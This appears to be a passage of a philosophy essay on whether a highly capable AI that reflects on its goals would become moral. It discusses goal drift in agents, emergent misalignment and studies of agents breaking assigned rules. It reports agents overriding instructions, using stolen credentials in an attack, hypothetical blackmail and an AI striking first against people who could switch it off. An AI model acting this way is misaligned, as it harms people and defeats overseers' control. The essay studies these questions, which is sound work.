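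Dennis also asks whether people could give an AI its values. Engineers have already designed systems in which rules limit what other parts may do, such as an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target. She sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also lead an AI to adopt new goals. If people could specify their values accurately and make them permanent, an AI might be both fully autonomous and friendly. Totschnig would reply that the AI has to recognise those values for itself, and that nobody can be sure it would.

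### Coexistence instead of control

Totschnig concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't hope to control a general AI. He had already argued in his 2019 paper that the problem is therefore probably political rather than technological. People would have to find a way to live in peace with other intelligent agents when each side could seriously harm the other.

In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that an AI might come to see humanity as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate us. Two sides that can destroy each other may both prefer peace, yet each has a reason to strike first if it expects the other to do so. He warns that attempts to control an AI could cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

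That danger exists even without full autonomy, since a coffee robot with a fixed goal also has a reason to regard people as a threat if they can switch it off. Negotiation requires each side to have something to fear or gain from the other, and a superintelligence far more powerful than humanity might not. While an AI is still weak enough to bargain with us, the controls that might provoke it may also prevent it from attacking.

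Totschnig's conclusion leaves us with the fear that a superintelligence could generate its own goals, very different from ours. The philosopher Wheeler starts from this fear in *Autonomy*. His intuition is that only a fully autonomous machine would pose this threat, so it would help to know what full autonomy requires.

Wheeler treats autonomy as a matter of degree, using three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden. An agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its behaviour, the more the mechanisms that direct it arise from within rather than from an outside design, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. He adds that a fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. He says this raises formidable philosophical problems, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether an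 agent needs consciousness to form one, but he warns against underestimating science's ability to make gradual progress on them. AI researchers already have methods for updating beliefs on new evidence, and some researchers think the brain updates its values in a similar way.

According to the dilemma, reflecting on its goals would make a capable AI safe. Wheeler begins with the worry that such reflection would make it dangerous, but he ends by suggesting that full autonomy might help. A self-driving car or a weapon that understood how its actions affect sentient beings, and could revise its plans in response, might avoid harm that a simpler machine would cause unknowingly. But he thinks this would work only if empathy for humankind shaped its plans, and full autonomy doesn't guarantee empathy.

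### Whether goal drift is a kind of reflection

AI agents based on language models sometimes depart from the goals people give them, which researchers call goal drift. If agents drifted because they had thought about their goals and judged them inadequate, this would be early evidence for Totschnig's argument.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage an investment portfolio in a simulated stock market. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as complaints from investors about poor returns, but never a direct order to change its goal.

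The researchers measured drift by comparing each agent's investments with those it made without any such pressure:

goal drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share invested in line with it under pressure

An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. Agents given a brief instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those given a brief instruction to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the researchers told the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal".

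In another test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to minimising emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made new investments that departed from its goal, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell shares it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 rounds of trading, and when the researchers added pressure towards profit, it usually misstated its goal at the end.

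An agent may appear to change its goal without having reconsidered it. Arike and colleagues replaced agents' earlier messages and actions with random strings of characters. The more of this gibberish an agent had in its record, the more it drifted from its goal. They concluded that agents tend to continue patterns from their own past behaviour, though they call this result only suggestive.

Newer models drift less on the same task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift under pressure in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But newer models often drifted too when they took over a portfolio after GPT-4o mini had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-market tests.

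If thinking about a goal tended to undermine it, models that reason at length before acting should drift more from their goals. Such models drifted less when they took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. When Menon and colleagues rewrote Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions halfway through a run, the version with extended reasoning adopted the new goal, while the version without it kept pursuing the old one. In these cases, reasoning seems to have helped models do as they were told. However, neither profit nor lower emissions is a monstrous goal, so the models had little reason to reject either.

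Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, let agents revise their own values. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and improved computer programs over 15 sessions, reading a short statement of values at the start of each. When the values stayed fixed, agents whose statement favoured bold changes generally did better than agents given no values, and those whose statement favoured caution did worse. When agents could rewrite their values, the differences narrowed because the best performers got worse and the worst got better. The agents may have fallen back on the model's usual habits. The study scored performance on programming tasks, so its results don't show whether the new values were morally better.

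The behaviour closest to what Totschnig describes appeared when an instruction conflicted with a value that a model had learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 tasks. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, but the code contained comments in favour of keeping it. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. A second AI model, used to check for deliberate violations, found the same trend. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini drifted from the rule much less.

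GPT-5 mini appeared to reject an instruction because of something it valued more. But the instruction was not a final goal, and the agent didn't question the importance of security. It may have been protecting a deeper goal, as the goal-preservation argument predicts. The value probably came from its training, which fits Dennis's suggestion that people might be able to give an AI its values.

Values of this kind don't always favour caution, and an agent that puts them above its instructions can disobey good instructions as well as bad ones. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, broke a rule that protected people's privacy in response to comments in the code that the full data would be more useful. Saebo and colleagues also warn that an attacker could invent a security problem to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction.

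## Whether understanding morality would make an AI care about it

According to premise 4 of the dilemma, a general AI that revised its goals would end up with moral ones. The obvious reason to expect this is that a superintelligence would understand morality far better than people do, but that supports the premise only if understanding what is right would make the AI want to do it. The AI could understand morality and still end up with worse goals, just as a doctor may know exactly what smoking does to the lungs and still smoke.

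Dung denies that intelligence would turn moral understanding into motivation. He points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but allows intelligence to bring skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers. But if it cared only about making paperclips, its moral conclusions would give it no motive to stop.

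Dung mentions a possible counterexample to his own view from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. Most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. Werner Heisenberg was perhaps the most striking exception. Their intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of those who left were Jewish, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose it. The rest may show only that intelligence helps people who already care about others work out what caring requires.

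### Whether intelligence and moral sensitivity grow together

Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) develops the idea that intelligence and ethical sensitivity share a root and are hard to separate. By ethical sensitivity he means reliably noticing what matters ethically in a situation and responding appropriately, so the term covers conduct as well as understanding.

Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. By nine months, infants can infer people's goals from their behavior. In their second year, they will try to help an adult who has failed at a task, even a stranger, without any promise of a reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist an adult's rule if they think it unfair or too harmful. Railton thinks general-purpose learning explains all of this. To predict other people, a child has to represent what they want and believe, which may differ from her own wants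 and beliefs. She needs the same skill to see that something she would enjoy might hurt somebody else.

Children also have to trust people before they have proof that those people are reliable, because the proof comes only from dealing with them. Railton reports that two-year-old humans and chimpanzees are about equally good at solving problems alone, but that the humans spontaneously join others in a shared task and divide the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees do not do. He regards this readiness to cooperate as part of human intelligence, since people learn most of what they know from one another.

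Brain scans fit this account, although Railton warns that firm conclusions would be premature. When people make moral judgements, they rely heavily on a network of brain regions that they also use to remember, imagine the future and infer what others are thinking. Psychopaths also fit the account, since they tend to have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others.

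Manipulative people are harder to explain because, as Railton accepts, people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and prosper for a long time by exploiting others' trust. He replies that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is easier than building one. Such people are more likely to play selfishly in experiments that test whether people trust one another with money, but no known human society mostly behaves that way.

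This reply offers little protection from a dangerous AI. An AI could exploit the universities, laboratories and libraries that humans have already built, even if it couldn't have created them. It could also cooperate only with other AIs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated closely with one another while breaking into the company's computers, much as Railton would expect of a group that solves problems well. Railton notes a similar "dark side" in children, who come to favour people they see as members of their own group.

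An AI could be sensitive to ethics in Railton's sense without human feelings, by modeling what people want and giving their goals weight for their own sake when it decides what to do. Ordinary learning might well teach an AI to model people, but the AI might still give their goals no weight, like an advertiser who exploits parents' guilt.

In children, understanding morality and caring about it may develop together because a child depends on other people for years. Railton hopes AI systems could also develop socially, as partners in human work, and he thinks a superintelligence should be able to see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". That may be true while people can still do things the AI needs. But an AI that cooperated only because people were useful would have no reason to continue once it could do everything better by itself, so Railton's hope depends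 on AI learning to value people for their own sake.

### Values absorbed from human writing

Language models might acquire human values more directly, from what people have written. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them.

Heylighen starts from the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. No computer could check them all. A 500-word answer built from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions, and in the real world there is no limit on what might happen next. Any intelligence must therefore ignore almost everything, and he thinks it needs values to decide what to ignore. In animals, knowledge and values evolved together. A bitter taste is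 unpleasant, and it also works as a prediction that the food may be poisonous.

A language model learns to predict how a text will continue. Most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, so the continuations it predicts will mostly be acceptable too. In Heylighen's example, a model that has to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong", and will not write "a type of motor sport". If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will propose machinery and materials. He puts the chance that it would propose human flesh as a raw material at zero, unless perhaps it had learned the idea from discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment.

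Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent agent needs values to pick out what is relevant, but they don't have to be moral values. AlphaZero, for example, can't check 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves. It learned which moves to consider by playing against itself, and its only standard was winning. Heylighen would reply that methods that work in chess don't work in the open world, where an agent needs many different values to cope. But an agent could have many values without having kind ones. A burglar walking down a street, for example, notices unlit windows, barking dogs and piled-up post, and ignores the architecture.

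The claim about human writing is also too optimistic. Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the texts would include plans for murder or theft, but libraries hold many crime novels, war memoirs and histories of successful coups. In a thriller, the plausible next step may be a murder. Developers also train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and this may teach a model that breaking a rule works. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used stolen credentials, although they had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about why theft is wrong.

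Heylighen does not expect models always to behave well. He imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail her boss, and he thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with further training. He also denies that AI has values of its own. In his view, a living thing has something at stake because it has to keep itself alive, while a language model has only "acquired preferences" and takes its goals from its users. This is why he does not fear that AI will want power. It also means that his paper gives little support to premise 4, because the models he describes learned to write decently from the decent writing people trained them on, rather than by reflecting on their goals and rejecting them.

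### Petersen's argument from complex goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an AI might reach morality by trying to work out what its own goal is. Programmers cannot write down every detail of a complicated goal in advance, as the difficulty of defining a paperclip suggests, so the AI will have to learn the rest.

It is not obvious how anyone could learn a final goal. If an AI changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was therefore the real final goal. If it changes its goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He answers that an agent can fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence, meaning the best overall fit among its goals and its beliefs about the world. Suppose an AI finds that its instructions both require and forbid paperclips less than 20 nanometres long.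 It has to give something up, and it can look for the change that best fits everything else it wants and believes. Coherence guides that choice, but it is too formal a standard to count as another goal.

Petersen does not think coherence is enough by itself. He cites the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to cause as much suffering as possible. So he adds claims about what a superintelligence would believe about itself.

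Petersen begins with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

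For a computer program, it is unclear who those future selves are. An AI could copy itself, change its body or merge its memories with another program's. Petersen expects it to see no important difference between a future self pursuing its goal and a separate descendant doing the same. He argues that it should also find out what its makers intended, because they passed a goal on to it just as it will pass one on to its descendants. If its maker was a mad scientist who wanted to kill everyone with paperclips, the AI would see that she too had inherited goals from others, and that no sharp line separates her goals from everyone else's. It would then have to fit all these goals together, which Petersen thinks is plausibly ethical reasoning.

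Petersen's step from an AI's descendants back to its makers, which he describes as his own addition to ideas that Bostrom accepts, is hard to defend. An AI has a reason to help its descendants because they will pursue its goal. It has no such reason to serve its makers if what they wanted differs from what it wants now. A woman whose parents had her so that someone would take over the farm may understand their plan and still become a dentist. Petersen could answer that she already has goals of her own, while the AI is still working out what its goal is. His argument is therefore strongest for an AI whose goal is very incomplete. An AI that was unsure only about how its goal applied to a few odd cases could consult its makers about those cases and otherwise ignore what they wanted.

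Coherence also doesn't determine how much weight an AI should give each creature's goals. For example, farmers and foxes want incompatible things, and shooting the foxes would end the conflict without giving any weight to what the foxes want.

Petersen also assumes that an AI learns its final goal by reasoning about it. But reinforcement learning may lead a system to pursue a complicated goal without reasoning about what the goal means or whether its parts fit together.

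Petersen estimates a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical. He finds each of his claims plausible, but his conclusion requires all of them to be true. To illustrate with invented numbers, six independent claims that each have an 82% chance of being true have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for an AI with a goal simple enough to program in full. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

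### Moral truths that motivate

A stronger argument for premise 4 would show that morality itself can move any agent that understands it. Häggström sets out what would have to be true, and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- **Moral realism:** there are objective moral truths.
- **Moral cognitivism, of a strong kind:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
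- **Moral internalism, of a strong kind:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them.

If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up making paperclips unless morality required them, which is unlikely. If internalism is false, it might keep making them. Häggström imagines telling an AI that plays Go that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments. The AI could agree, reply that it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments, and carry on. Proving to it that the commandments were objectively binding would not obviously change its answer.

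One argument that an AI could at least discover moral truths is based on a comparison with mathematics. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and people don't learn by observation that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If intelligence can find mathematical truths, perhaps it can find moral ones too. However, practical failures, such as a bridge collapsing, can reveal mathematical mistakes. An AI with false moral beliefs could still build excellent bridges, so it might never encounter anything that corrected those beliefs.

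#### What philosophers believe

Dung says that these premises are "reasonably popular" among philosophers. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, for the views of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality:

| View | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
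| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

The opposite of internalism is externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right yet have no motivation to do it. The survey did not ask whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says doubts that they can play only a minor role in current debates.

If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% would accept both realism and internalism (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27). The real share is probably smaller because, as Dung notes, moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. Fewer metaethicists accept the combination that premise 4 requires than accept moral realism, though a survey can't establish which view is true.

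Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. They claim only that moral judgements motivate those who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might not meet it. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A man who has promised to help a friend move house may have some motivation to keep his promise, but stay in bed because he wants more strongly to avoid the rain. An AI could likewise have some motivation to spare humanity but a stronger one to make paperclips.

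#### The amoralist

Dung grants, for the sake of argument, a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. He uses the example of the amoralist to argue that a superintelligence could still be dangerous.

Imagine a professor of moral philosophy who gives her students wise advice and writes brilliant papers on why cruelty is wrong, but is unmoved by any of it and is cruel whenever it suits her. Externalists say she knows what is right and does not care. Strong internalists cannot say this. They don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she does not *sincerely* judge cruelty to be wrong. Perhaps she uses "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong", or lacks the full concept.

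A superintelligence could be like this professor. It could say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism does not rule this out. It implies only that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgement, which, Dung remarks, "is not comforting". Similarly, defining a vegetarian as someone who does not eat meat does not stop anyone from eating it.

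A defender of the Tall Order might reply that a superintelligence must surpass humans in every domain, including ethics, so it would have real moral knowledge, and that this knowledge would motivate it. But if a judgement counts as moral only when it motivates, intelligence alone may not be enough to make moral judgements. The professor, for example, is as clever as her colleagues and lacks only their motivation. Building more motivation into moral knowledge therefore gives us less reason to expect every superintelligence to have that knowledge.

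A moral realist could instead claim that, as a matter of psychology, anyone who fully grasped how terrible suffering is would want to prevent it. If true, this would link understanding to caring, and Dung's point about the meaning of moral judgements does not refute it. But the claim needs evidence, and nearly all the available evidence comes from creatures that can suffer themselves. An AI that could not suffer might have a perfect theory of pain without ever grasping pain in the way that is supposed to make one want to prevent it.

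Some agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved a little like amoralists when they noted that they were exceeding their instructions and carried on. It is unclear whether they were sincerely judging their actions or only making the kind of remark that their training made likely.

Häggström remarks that the universe would be "beautifully benign" if the Tall Order were true. The laws of nature would allow matter to arrange itself into intelligent beings, and would also guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent being tried to make the world better. This shows how much anyone who relies on the Tall Order has to assume, though it doesn't prove the Tall Order false.

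### Whether final goals are like hunger

If understanding does not change final goals, Dung has to explain why people often seem to change theirs when they reflect on their lives. He suggests that our final goals may really be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. People do not revise these drives, however much they think about them, and an AI's goal of making paperclips might be equally fixed.

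Hunger strikers are a problem for this comparison. They refuse food for weeks for a cause, and some die. Dung could reply that they still feel hungry, so they have overruled their drive without revising it. But people threatened by an AI would care about what it did, and they would be satisfied if it consistently overruled its desire for paperclips.

The comparison works better for an agent with only one drive. A hunger striker can refuse food because she cares about something else. If she cared only about food, she would have no reason to refuse it. Dung's paperclip maximiser has only one drive by stipulation, but an AI that had learned from human writing and feedback might have many, some of them concerned with other people. Reflection might then lead it to act on one drive against another.

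Dung also argues, without relying on the comparison, that humans and AI systems are so different that intelligence might be independent of final goals in AI even if it is not in us. His evidence is that reinforcement learning works with almost any reward. He says that opponents of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities, and showing that a superintelligence would be good at ethics does not establish this.

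Besides the open question about complex real-world tasks, Dung admits that this evidence may not apply to systems trained in other ways. Some philosophers think that a system trained only to imitate correct examples cannot have goals at all. Commercial language models are an intermediate case, since they first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Dung says that most of his case removes objections to the orthogonality thesis without directly establishing it.

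The argument also assumes that a system's reward determines its final goal. Dung defends this with an undemanding notion of a goal, on which having a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour. But training may produce a goal that matches the reward only in familiar conditions. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children, but their descendants invented contraception. Such mismatches make it harder for engineers to give an AI exactly the goal they choose. They do not help defend premise 4, though, because an AI rewarded for kindness might likewise learn something that only resembles kindness.

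### What happens when training makes a model behave worse

Railton suggests that intelligence and moral sensitivity have a common source. If so, making an AI's conduct much worse should also make it worse at solving problems, which researchers can test.

Training a finished model a little further on new examples is called fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

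*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial data and then tried to undo some of the damage. They had already found a pattern in the internal activity of the original, well-behaved model that corresponded to honesty. They now used this pattern to push the fine-tuned model towards honesty while it wrote its answers, a technique known as steering, and compared two ways of doing so:

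| Model | Misaligned answers (%) | Average alignment score | Honesty score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial data | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuned, first steering method | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned, second steering method | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6 |

Fine-tuning had made the model less honest, but steering it with a pattern taken from the original model raised its honesty score above the original's. The researchers infer that fine-tuning had not changed the direction in which the model represents honesty internally.

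This looks like a small-scale separation of knowing from caring, because the model seems to have kept some representation of honesty while acting on it less. But a model may have an internal pattern that researchers can use to make it more honest and still be far from understanding why honesty matters. Steering also only partly repaired the rest of the model's conduct, and more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Llama-3.3-70B is much less capable than the leading models of 2026, which might respond differently.

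None of these scores measures how well the model solves problems, so they don't show whether its abilities suffered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that the usual test for emergent misalignment does not separate bad conduct from a general loss of capability. A model that gives terrible medical advice, for example, may have become malicious or just bad at medicine. The test's results can also shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

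*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes a benchmark that would help test Railton's hypothesis. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and it reports capability, coherence and refusals separately. It pairs each harmful set of training examples with a similar harmless set, which matters because any fine-tuning can make a model worse at other things. If harmful examples damaged a model's problem-solving more than the matching harmless ones did, that would be some evidence that ethics and problem-solving share a root. If a model became much less ethical but remained just as capable, the hypothesis would look doubtful for language models, though it might still be true of children.

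Training a model to give reckless financial advice can make it behave badly in other areas, which we would not expect if the model stored each of its values separately. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models' internal activity in fairly similar ways on the training examples and on separate test questions. This suggests that some of a model's values are linked, as Heylighen would expect, but it also suggests that training that corrupts one good value can corrupt others linked to it.

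The damage was broad but worse on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the scores on particular questions from the models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. How a model turns out therefore seems to depend on its earlier state as well as on the new examples.

In all these experiments, researchers changed the models' conduct. No model reflected on its values and decided to become worse, so the results are evidence about whether a model can be capable without behaving well, but not about how reflection would change its values. They do show how hard it can be to tell from conduct whether a model has good values. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it. The model passes the standard tests but still behaves badly when something in a conversation triggers the misalignment.

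## Whether a dangerous AI needs the kind of agency Kantians describe

Dung's amoralist treats morality as a subject she can master and then ignore. Philosophers who follow Kant think nobody who acts for reasons can do this without inconsistency, because acting for a reason commits a person to morality. If they are right, both horns of the dilemma gain support. A machine that can't act for reasons is not really an agent, which may make it seem less of a threat, and one that can is committed to respecting everyone else.

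The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed the best-known modern version of this argument in her books *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009). She was writing about human beings, so anyone applying the argument to machines has to check what each step assumes about the agent.

### From having a desire to valuing everyone

Korsgaard starts from a difference between people and other animals. A thirsty animal that sees water drinks it, unless something frightens it off. A thirsty person can also notice her thirst and ask whether it is a good reason to drink, perhaps because the water belongs to someone else. Once she has asked, she can't settle the question by how thirsty she is. She has to decide whether to endorse the desire, and Korsgaard calls a motive endorsed in this way a "reason".

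Endorsing a desire means adopting a principle. If wanting the water is a reason to take it, it is also a reason on similar occasions. Korsgaard judges a principle as a whole, the act together with the reason for it, and uses an example from Plato to show why. A man may keep his own weapon because he wants it, and he may refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and might hurt someone. But he may not refuse to return yours because he wants it. The reason and the act are each acceptable in other cases, so the fault lies in combining them.

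Acting on a principle does not rule out selfishness. A principle could cover only the desire of the moment, the interests of the agent's whole life, or the interests of every rational being. Korsgaard thinks which of these an agent chooses depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as mother, citizen or psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who values being one has a reason to keep her patients' secrets. Someone who sees herself only as the steward of her own interests will be an egoist.

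A psychiatrist can leave her profession, and she can ask why being a psychiatrist should matter. Korsgaard answers that a creature who reflects needs *some* practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons and couldn't act. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must therefore value being the kind of creature who needs one. Kant called what she values "humanity", meaning the capacity to choose one's ends by reason, which a machine could in principle have.

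Some readers objected that a thing can be necessary for everything valuable without being valuable itself. Concerts require air, for example, but we don't praise the air for them. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) replies that we normally value people by treating what matters to them as worth pursuing. Someone who pursues her own interests just because they are hers is therefore already valuing herself.

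The argument still has to show that a person who values her own humanity must also value other people's. Korsgaard holds that reasons are not private, and that a person who understands someone else's reasons can't simply treat them as irrelevant to her own decisions.

Each step assumes something about the agent:

| Step | What the agent must be like |
|---|---|
| It asks whether to act on an impulse | It can think about its own motives, and they don't move it automatically |
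| It acts on what it endorses as a reason | The thought that it ought to do something can move it |
| It adopts a principle for similar occasions | It sees itself as one agent over time |
| It chooses the principle by its practical identity | It values itself under some description |
| It values its own rational agency | It keeps asking why its identities matter until it gets this far |
| It values everyone's rational agency | It treats other agents' reasons as reasons for itself |

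In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) calls the ability in the second row normative self-government. She thinks biologists miss it when they look for the beginnings of morality in the altruistic behaviour of apes. A chimpanzee may help another because it wants to, but a person can also help because she thinks she should.

An agent could have everything in the table and still behave badly. Korsgaard says that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power, which is why people feel guilt. When she calls humans the only moral animals, she means that only humans can act on principles and can therefore be morally good or evil. She concludes that a reflective agent is committed to morality, but the dilemma also requires that such an agent would live up to its commitment.

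### Applying the argument to machines

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply a related argument to AI. They call a machine independent if it is free of human control, and they agree that machines of this kind are a threat. A caregiver robot, for example, might put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. They reserve the word "autonomous" for a machine that acts for reasons, and argue that it can't be unethical:

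1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore an autonomous action can't be unethical.

Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action because the person has a reason for it, even if the reason is a poor one, whereas a hiccup has only causes and so is not an action.

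Hooker and Kim support their third premise with two main principles. The generalization principle requires an agent's reasons for an action to be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everybody did so, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop being convenient. The test permits some lies. When office workers in Amsterdam told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was hiding, their purpose was to avoid giving the family away. They would have achieved that purpose even if everyone who shared it had lied and the police had believed nobody.

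Their other principle forbids an agent to choose plans that interfere with other agents' plans. If I override you for certain reasons, I have to accept that you could have the same reasons to override me. I would then be endorsing interference with my own decisions, which Hooker and Kim consider a contradiction.

A paperclip maximiser probably would not have to contradict itself. Suppose it plans to kill anyone whose death would lead to more paperclips. If every agent with that reason did the same, the plan would still produce paperclips, so the plan passes the generalization principle, as the lie that protected Anne Frank does. The maximiser can also accept that others might override it for the same reason, because it would want them to destroy it if that led to more paperclips.

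Hooker and Kim's treatment of plans makes this reply possible. They say a robot may drag you out of the path of a car you haven't seen, because your plan was to cross the road only if no car was coming. All of the maximiser's plans could likewise include the condition "unless stopping me would produce more paperclips". Its reasons would then be coherent, even though it would treat people monstrously.

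Hooker and Kim's conclusion also has an odd consequence for human beings. If unethical behaviour is never an exercise of agency, then a thief who spends months planning a burglary isn't acting when he carries it out. Korsgaard avoids this by treating a bad action as a defective action, much as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. On her view, an AI that did terrible things could still be an agent.

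Hooker and Kim do not predict that people will build truly autonomous machines. They call building them a daunting challenge that engineers may meet only in limited areas such as driving and household chores. They advise making sure that machines don't become independent without also becoming autonomous. This advice would be pointless if a machine had to be autonomous to be dangerous.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers considers a more ambitious use of Kant, applying it to Good's idea of machines that design ever more intelligent successors. If greater intelligence brings greater rationality, and a fully rational being would be fully moral, then an "intelligence explosion" would also be a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values, but he says he can't be certain.

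Chalmers lists several ways the Kantian prediction could fail. Intelligence might not bring rationality, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. In the second case, it would be easy to show that fully rational beings are moral, but we would have little reason to expect a machine good at science and strategy to be rational in that sense. Intelligence might also influence an AI's values without improving them.

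The downside if Kant is right, Chalmers points out, is that people would find it harder to decide the values of later AI systems, since a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

### Animals, wantons and corporations

A dangerous AI would have to pursue its goals effectively. It would need everything in the table above only if effectiveness required all of it, and Korsgaard's own work on animals suggests that it doesn't.

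Korsgaard thinks that animals act. Kohler (2021) explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals* that she judges human and animal action by the same basic standard, whether the agent keeps itself going as the agent it is. An animal's instincts let it perceive what to do. Korsgaard's example in *Valuing Our Humanity* is an antelope that sees a lion and knows "to run" without knowing that it has a *reason* to run, which doesn't stop it from getting away.

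Korsgaard distinguishes reason from intelligence. An intelligent animal learns how things in the world are connected, so it can respond well to situations that its instincts didn't prepare it for. Reason, on her account, is the ability to look inward and ask whether a motive justifies what it inclines one to do. A Kantian might say that an antelope couldn't overpower humanity because it lacks reason, but its limited intelligence could also explain this. Korsgaard's distinction puts no upper limit on how much an unreflective creature could learn about the world, so an AI might have far more intelligence in this sense than any human and no reason at all.

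In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a different kind of unreflective agent, the *wanton*, who has desires but does not care which of them moves him to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but usually takes the drug anyway. The other may also have conflicting desires, but does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt says a wanton can be good at reasoning about how to get what he wants, but never considers whether his desires are worth acting on.

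Korsgaard thinks that no human adult can be a wanton. On her view, someone who always follows the desire of the moment must be treating that desire as a reason, and so has adopted a principle, though a poor one. Her argument depends on how human minds work, so a machine built differently could be a wanton.

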